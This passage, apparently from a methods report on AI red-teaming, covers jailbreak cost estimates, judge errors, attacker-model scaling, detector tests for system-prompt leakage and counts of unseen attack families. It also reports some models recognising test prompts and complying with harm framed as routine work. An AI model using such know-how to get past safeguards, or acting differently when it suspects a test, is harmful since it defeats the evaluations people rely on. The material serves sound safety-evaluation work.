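Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and publish them mainly so that experts can find out where they disagree. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios. In the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates while playing five invented cybersecurity experts. On the scenario that both assessed, Claude's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the human experts', and its answers varied less. Like the generated personas in red teaming, these invented experts may add no independent evidence.

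Another assumption in the models is that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, so the models leave out any effect of safeguards. A developer who wanted to know how much a safeguard reduces the damage would have to add a factor for it.

### The attacker's cost

An average success rate alone can hide differences that matter to an attacker. Suppose an attacker has 100 jailbreaks. On one model, each works on a different 5% of harmful requests. On a second model, five work on every request and the rest never work. The average attack success rate is 5% on both models, but only the second has jailbreaks that always work, and an attacker who tries the 100 in random order will find one of them after about 17 tries on average.

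Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, from the safety organization FAR.AI, therefore estimate what it costs to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Roughly,

cost = price per attempt × number of jailbreaks tried × attempts per jailbreak

with a correction for jailbreaks that are nearly the same. Their imagined attacker has a limited budget and tries each jailbreak on eight requests. If it works on at least half, the attacker continues to about a hundred requests to confirm that it is reliable, and stops at the first jailbreak that passes.

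On this basis, a universal jailbreak for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 cost between $102 and $206 in four of the five domains, and one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost between $307 and $581. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimate with 95% confidence that this attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find one, if one exists.

The dollar amounts depend heavily on the attacker's behaviour. If the attacker skips the quick test on eight requests, the cost rises to between $719 and $954 for Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini. Varying this and other settings did not change the order of the models, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

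The prices also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they leave out the attacker's working time, the omission that Apruzzese and colleagues had criticized. Skill also matters a great deal. Of 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with 385 of 500 that an experienced red-teamer assembled. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target's answers, so the $14,200 figure doesn't apply to an attacker who learns from each refusal.

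The judge's errors may have affected some results. On 600 human-labelled answers, it wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. These rates slightly understate its errors, because the researchers rechecked only the answers on which the judge and the labellers disagreed. In biology, it missed a third of the real successes. If that rate held for every jailbreak, one that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% cut-off.

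This could help explain why Timm and colleagues found no universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 or Gemini. However, the judge recognized ten against an older Grok model, so it can't always miss a third. Readers can notice this problem only because the report includes both the cut-off and the error rates.

### Can a record help attackers?

A list of untested languages or excluded harms could show attackers where to try first. Carlini and colleagues follow an old principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may still keep a small amount of information secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the system.

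This rule works fairly well for synthetic data. A developer can keep test prompts secret, because a model can write new ones if they leak. The general threat model can be public, since attackers already know their own goals and budgets. Gaps in testing are harder to classify. An attacker can discover a weakly protected language by trying it, so secrecy at best delays the discovery, and the developer should use the delay to test the language.

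Developers can also give different readers different versions of a report. Timm and colleagues removed details of successful jailbreaks from their public report and sent the full version to AI companies before publication. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request the full version. This seems a reasonable compromise, although everyone else has to trust that some of those readers will check the omitted details.

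### Can a record become a ritual?

People can complete a form without thinking about it. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) includes answers to Carlini and colleagues' checklist for evaluating defences. Next to the instruction to state a precise threat model, it mostly lists features that its defence lacks, such as an attack detector, and gives no goal or budget for the attacker. The risk sections of model cards on Hugging Face are mostly empty, which shows the problem on a larger scale. *Datasheets for Datasets* tries to prevent this by stating that its questions are not a checklist, but people can easily ignore that warning.

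Requiring evidence and a possible refutation for each choice makes it harder to fill in the form with copied text. It would also help if a reviewer tested one or two rows, starting with a guess that could change the result. In the romance-fraud example, that might be the limit of five attempts, which the developer chose to fit its own budget.

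## Testing how far a result depends on its assumptions

A team can test many of its written assumptions without waiting for new evidence about attackers. It can change an assumption, recalculate the result and check whether the conclusion still holds. The table lists five ways to do this.

| Audit | Input | Steps | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Failure rate for each threat type, several plausible mixes of threats | Recalculate the overall rate for each mix, with untested types at 0% and then at 100% | A range of failure rates | Threat types that nobody listed |
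| Component swap | The pipeline and an alternative for each part | Replace one part, keep the others, repeat the test | Spread of failure rates, changes in model rankings | Assumptions that all the alternatives share |
| Leaving out a family | Training attacks sorted into families | Train without one family, test on it, repeat for each family | Failure rate on each unfamiliar family | Attacks unlike any family in the dataset |
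| Outside comparison | Synthetic prompts, and prompts from real users or independent testers | Train a classifier to tell them apart, then study what it relies on | A list of differences | Attackers missing from the outside sample |
| Estimating the unseen | Attacks sorted into families and counted | Calculate from the overlap between teams, or from families found only once | Estimated number or probability of unseen families | Attacks that the search could never produce |

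### Reweighting the results

The invented chatbot from the opening section fails on 2% of direct requests and 10% of role-play requests. Nobody has tested it on split requests, which make up 40% of real attacks in that example, so its overall failure rate could be anywhere from 3.6% to 43.6%. In practice, the team would have to guess the mix of attack types, so it should repeat the calculation with other mixes it finds plausible.

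| Direct, role-play and split requests | Contribution of tested types | Possible overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 3.4 points | 3.4% to 13.4% |
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 3.6 points | 3.6% to 43.6% |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 6.4 points | 6.4% to 26.4% |

The lower limits are fairly close together, while the upper limits depend mostly on how common split requests are. The team would therefore learn much more from testing a few split requests than from debating the balance between direct requests and role-play. Suppose it tries 20 split requests and the chatbot fails on 10. The 95% interval for the failure rate on split requests is then about 27% to 73%. With the 30/30/40 mix, the overall range narrows to about 14.5% to 32.7%, less than half its former width.

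Tested types also need a range of possible failure rates, even when the model never fails in the test. AdvBench has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that if they are independent, a model that fails on none of them could still have a true failure rate of up to 0.57%. If only 207 of the prompts are distinct, as Golchin and Wetter's count of near-duplicates suggests, the limit rises to about 1.4%.

Reweighting can also show whether a comparison between models depends on the mix of requests. Suppose a second chatbot fails on 4% of direct requests and 6% of role-play requests. Across these two types combined, the original chatbot is safer only if direct requests are more than twice as common as role-play requests. People who disagree about the exact shares may still agree on whether direct requests are that common.

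Other fields use the same arithmetic. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) divides a model's overall accuracy into two parts, one for situations with enough examples in the data and one for situations with too few. Setting a minimum number of examples is a useful refinement, because a single prompt hardly tests a threat type. In a database of 275 hospital admissions, the paper estimates that clinical situations with fewer than five examples account for about 95% of the probability. But this figure depends on how finely the researchers divide the situations, just as grid coverage depends on the choice of axes.

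Yu and colleagues did something similar for safety data when they weighted one model's failures by how often each topic appears in WildChat, but they used only one mix of topics. No published study appears to have recalculated a safety result under several threat mixes with limits for the untested part, although the calculation needs no new data.

### Swapping one component at a time

In a component swap, the team replaces the instructions, attacker model, seeds or judge and keeps everything else the same. Feffer and colleagues' 45 sets of instructions are an example. The team should run each version several times, or it may mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the swap.

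The judge is the easiest component to replace, since the team can rescore answers it has already stored. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) rescored answers from six target models using 12 versions of a judge's instructions. Agreement between the resulting rankings, measured by Kendall's tau (1 means identical rankings), averaged 0.89. This means that, on average, two versions ordered fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models differently. The safest and least safe models kept their places, while some in the middle changed theirs. The effect on particular harms was much larger. For example, the measured rate of harmful answers to copyright requests varied by 39.6 percentage points.

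Two other papers that compared judges had similar results. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), a keyword judge and a language model judge gave different success rates for 79 models but ranked them similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) had four judges rescore the same answers to two versions of an attack. All four agreed about which version worked better, but the success rates they gave differed by a factor of two to four. They disagreed about whether code that had a working structure but lacked the harmful part should count as a success.

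Changing the judge therefore seems to affect success rates more than the ranking of clearly different models. The ranking of attacks is less stable. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, translation went from the most to the least successful attack when the judge changed.

Replacing the attacker can change a result substantially, as Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They removed the safeguards from 22 open-weight models so that the models would write attacks, and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Each attacker used established methods such as PAIR on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam.

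Success against a particular target depended on the gap between the two models' abilities. Let a be the attacker's exam score and t the target's, both as fractions. The researchers' typical curve is

gap = ln[a / (1 − a)] − ln[t / (1 − t)]

ln[ASR / (1 − ASR)] = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

where ASR is the attack success rate. For a target that scores 80% on the exam, the curve predicts a success rate of about 2% for an attacker that scores 40%, 9% for one that scores 62% (roughly the strongest attacker in the study) and 31% for one that also scores 80%. The target and its safeguards are the same in all three cases.

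A developer who keeps using the same attacker will therefore tend to see attack success rates fall as target models become more capable, even if the targets' safety training is no better. The newer targets do resist that attacker better, but real attackers can also switch to stronger models, so a low success rate measured with an old attacker may soon be out of date.

The exam score is a rough measure of how well a model attacks and defends. Four early Llama models resisted attackers much better than their scores would predict, probably because of heavy safety training. An attacker trained for red teaming could also do better than its score suggests. Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve, but they treat a person as an attacker with an exam score of 89.8% who uses the same methods as the models. People also invent new methods,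 so the forecast is much less well supported than the findings about existing models.

An attacker's usefulness depends on the task as well as its success rate. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 attempts by different models to break into the same computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded fully in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%, but GPT-4o-mini took 98 different routes in 100 runs. A team that wants to check a known weakness reliably would choose Gemini Flash-Lite, while a team looking for new weaknesses might prefer GPT-4o-mini.

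When an attack finds no weakness, Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same attack on a reference model known to have the weakness. Suppose a series of attacks would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and, because of judge errors or other flaws, against 10% of acceptably safe ones. If the series fails, the odds that the tested model is unsafe fall by a factor of (1 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.90) = 9. If the series would instead succeed against 85% of the safe models, a failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. According to Kaur, laboratories often build suitable reference models, but almost none report how often their attacks succeed on them.

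Changing the seeds can also change how models rank. When Golchin and Wetter rewrote requests to remove triggering cues, the new ranking of the models was almost unrelated to the old one. Replacing a whole benchmark changes all the components at once. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks and checks whether different kinds of safety evaluation rank models similarly. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, no more than chance could explain.

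Changing one component at a time can miss combined effects. For example, when Panfilov and colleagues swapped the judge that guides PAIR, a more capable judge raised the success rate of the attack it ranked highest but barely changed how often at least one of 25 attacks succeeded, so the judge's effect depended on the number of attempts. With three options for each of four components, a team needs 9 runs to change them one at a time and 81 to try every combination. A small team can at least test the combinations it has reason to suspect.

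Reporting every result makes it harder to select a favourable one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which studies how the software around a model affects its measured safety, repeats its main analysis with 18 combinations of choices, such as which models and benchmarks to include. A further exploratory analysis uses 384 combinations. Correcting how the main analysis calculated its uncertainty changed 13 of 54 verdicts from "not significant" to "significant". A safety team could likewise publish the lowest, middle and highest failure rates from its swaps, and any changes in ranking.

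### Leaving out one attack family

To see whether a defence depends on training examples of a particular strategy, the team removes one attack family from the training data, trains the defence and tests it on that family. The team then puts the family back and repeats the process with the next one. This takes one training run per family, so it is easier with a small filter than with a large chatbot. The method tests only new attack families, not the other kinds of novelty described in the section on safety training.

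*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) applied the procedure to a detector for attempts to make a chatbot reveal its developer's hidden instructions. The paper left out each of four attack families in turn, and the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the unfamiliar attacks with no false alarms.

This result is less reassuring than it looks. Although each of the four families came from a different published attack method, they all had the same goal, so they may have had a lot in common. The harmless prompts for training and testing also came from one pool, so a detector could do equally well by learning to recognize that pool and treat everything else as an attack. A test with harmless prompts from another source could rule this out.

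*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) shows that a detector's results on left-out types of jailbreak can depend on how similar they are to the types in its training data. The detector was nearly perfect on three left-out types, but all three belonged to a larger group called "privilege escalation", so the training data still contained similar jailbreaks. The detector was less likely to catch jailbreaks with more distinctive strategies.

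Teams should therefore leave out whole groups of related families as well as single ones. They should report the result for each group, because an average can hide one that the defence misses completely. Even this can't show how the defence would handle a strategy missing from the dataset. The results for Feng and colleagues' filters suggest how much worse performance can be when the new material is really different.

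### Comparing the data with outside material

A classifier can reveal differences between synthetic and real prompts that the team hasn't thought of. The team should first match the two samples for subject and length, or the classifier may learn only that one set has more questions about chemistry. The team then mixes equal numbers of both, trains the classifier on part of the mixture and tests it on the rest. An accuracy near 50% means this classifier can't distinguish synthetic prompts from real ones, although a better one might. If accuracy is high, the team examines the words or features the classifier relies on and decides which could affect the target.

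Williams and colleagues used a similar test to improve their simulated tool results. Over eight rounds, they alternated between improving the simulator and improving the model that tried to detect its output, until the detector did little better than chance. This procedure is demanding, but both roles used GPT-5.4, so the detector may have missed mistakes it would also make.

The target's internal activity can also be evidence. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to separate test prompts from ordinary ones, then applied it to four datasets about deception. The classifier marked 37% of the prompts in one dataset as test-like and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. The entries in the 37% dataset were short and resembled real situations, which may explain the difference.

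Making a scenario more realistic can change which failures it reveals. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario and simulates the environment of the model under test. They showed the model under test a simulated transcript and a real one and asked which was more realistic. If it could not tell them apart, it would choose the simulated one half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the simulated transcript in 10% of comparisons, Claude Opus 4.8 in 2%, GPT-5.5 in 1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 14%.

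They then had a copy of the target criticize each planned step and choose the most realistic revision. The simulation's share of wins rose to 26%, 7%, 6% and 23%. In the original scenarios, the harm was often announced openly and Sonnet refused. Sonnet went along with it more often in the revised scenarios, where it was part of routine work. GPT-5.5's score for worrying behaviour fell, partly because the revised scenarios no longer contained the blunt requests it had obeyed.

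Copies of the target model both guided the revisions and judged the result, so the scenarios may have improved mainly in ways that this model can detect. The main comparison used only 20 real transcripts, all from WildChat, whose conversations lack the tools that appear in many Petri scenarios. Some revised scenarios drifted from their instructions, but realism still improved among those that did not.

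The team can learn little about attackers from a sample of ordinary use, so it should also ask independent testers to write attacks. The testers should receive the harmful goals but not the synthetic prompts, which could influence them. The team then sorts the testers' attacks and the synthetic prompts into attack families and looks for families that appear only in the testers' set. These are gaps in the synthetic data that the team can fill immediately.

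### Estimating how many attack families nobody found

The number of families that both groups found also gives a clue to how many they both missed. Biologists use the same idea, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later catch a second sample. If a third of the second sample has marks, the first catch probably included about a third of the population. When n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two samples and m is the number in both, the estimated total is

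N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one team finds 40 attack families, another finds 30, and 12 appear in both sets. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The teams have seen 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 families, so about 42 remain unfound. The estimate is rough because the overlap is small, and a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 65 to 130.

Now suppose both teams use the same attacker model and have 24 families in common. The estimated total falls to 50 families, of which the teams have seen 46, so the search appears 92% complete. But the shared model may have led both teams to the same families, in which case the estimate is too low and the search is less complete than it appears.

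*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that the formula assumes independent samples and an equal chance of catching each member of the population. Even if teams work independently, some attack families will probably be easier to find than others. For example, suppose there are 100 families, and each team has a 70% chance of finding each of the 40 easy ones and a 5% chance of finding each of the 60 hard ones. On average, each team will find 31 families and they will have about 20 in common, which gives an estimate of about 49, less than half the true number. If the teams divide the work, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

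*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) notes that software engineers have used capture–recapture to estimate how many defects two inspectors missed. No published study appears to have applied the method to red-teaming data. The overlap between the two teams' attacks also depends on how finely they define a family, so one person should sort both sets without knowing which team wrote each attack.

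The Good–Turing estimate needs only one sample. It uses the families that appeared exactly once:

chance that the next attack belongs to an unseen family ≈ f₁ / n

If f₁ attack families appear exactly once among n successful attacks, about f₁/n of further successes from the same generator should belong to new families. With 30 such families among 1,000 successes, that is about 3%. The minimum number of unseen families can be estimated as f₁² / (2f₂), where f₂ is the number of families seen exactly twice. If 15 families appear twice, at least 30 probably remain unseen, although together they should account for only about 3% of further successes.

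The percentage can be quite uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that, with 95% probability, the error is at most 1/n + 2.42 √(ln 80 / n). With 1,000 attacks, this bound is 16 percentage points. The actual error will usually be much smaller, but a 19% chance that the next attack is new is still within the bound.

Böhme (2018) brought these methods to automated software testing in *STADS*. A tool called a fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs, and each route an input takes through the program counts as a species. Fuzzers favour inputs similar to those that have already revealed new routes, so the samples are not independent. The estimates were still fairly accurate in tests of six programs, totalling 8.2 months of running time. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if the fuzzer has found no errors, the Good–Turing estimate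 also gives an upper limit for the chance that the next input reveals one, because an error would be a new species.

A trained attacker can make the estimate misleading. As the attacker settles on a few successful strategies, families that appear only once become rarer and the estimate approaches zero, even though many unseen families may still exist. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies a similar method to changes in prompts, warns that its estimates cover only what its own sampling process has not yet drawn.

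Some researchers use these estimates to decide when to stop searching. In *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026), the search can stop only once the estimated chance that the next item belongs to a new category is below 5% and the estimated number of missing categories is below one. The categories in that paper are of software vulnerabilities, not attacks on language models.

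A team that checks its estimate every day and stops testing when the result looks good will sometimes stop because of luck. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) give an upper limit that stays valid however often the team checks. In their method, an imaginary gambler bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some value u. In a simplified version, each test multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + u if it reveals nothing new and by u if it reveals a new kind of failure. If the true chance is still u or more, the bets are not in the gambler's favour, and the probability of ever reaching 20 times the original stake is at most 5%. Reaching that amount is therefore good evidence that the chance has fallen below u. With u = 10%, this takes 32 tests if none reveals a new kind of failure, and many more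 if some do.

In a test on records of real coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 categories, the full method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. A version that relied partly on an imperfect judge needed only 896 trusted labels but 8,943 sessions. The failures in these records were ordinary coding failures, not the results of attacks. The method also does not account for the severity of failures, and it assumes that future tasks come from a known distribution. That assumption would not hold for attackers who change tactics.

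### Forecasting rare failures

A developer may also want to know how often a known kind of failure will appear when a model receives far more requests than it did in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the chance of a harmful answer to each test request, even those the model usually refuses. They then use the ten highest values to predict the highest chance in a larger set of requests.

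Their method assumes that −log p(N) shrinks by the same factor each time N grows tenfold, where p(N) is the chance that the worst of N requests gets a harmful answer. For example, if p is one in a million for the worst of 100 requests and one in ten thousand for the worst of 1,000, then −log p (in base 10) falls from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. The next two values are 2.67 and 1.78, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. A test of 1,000 requests might therefore produce no harmful answers even though, according to the forecast, some later requests will have a substantial chance of producing one, particularly if an attacker repeats them.

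The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a safety test.

Most of these experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful answer, which takes fewer resources than judging many full answers but leaves out other ways of giving the same help. All the requests for each substance also came from one model with one set of instructions. Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt. Their method can therefore correct for a test that is too small, but not for one that leaves out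 a type of attack.

### An order of work for a small team

A team with little time can begin with the audits that use data it already has:

1. List the threat types that the data leave out, choose three plausible mixes and calculate the range for each.
2. Rescore the stored answers with a different judge, and have people check a sample of both successes and failures.
3. Write and test about 20 prompts for the untested type that contributes most to the range.
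4. Repeat part of the test with a stronger attacker model and different instructions, allowing more attempts.
5. Ask someone outside the team to write attacks for the same goals, then look for families missing from the synthetic data.

If the team is training a filter, it should add a test with one group of attack families left out. Capture–recapture and Good–Turing can wait until the team can sort attacks into families consistently. If a single failure could be catastrophic, outside experts should come first instead, because the most important question is whether the data contain the threat at all.
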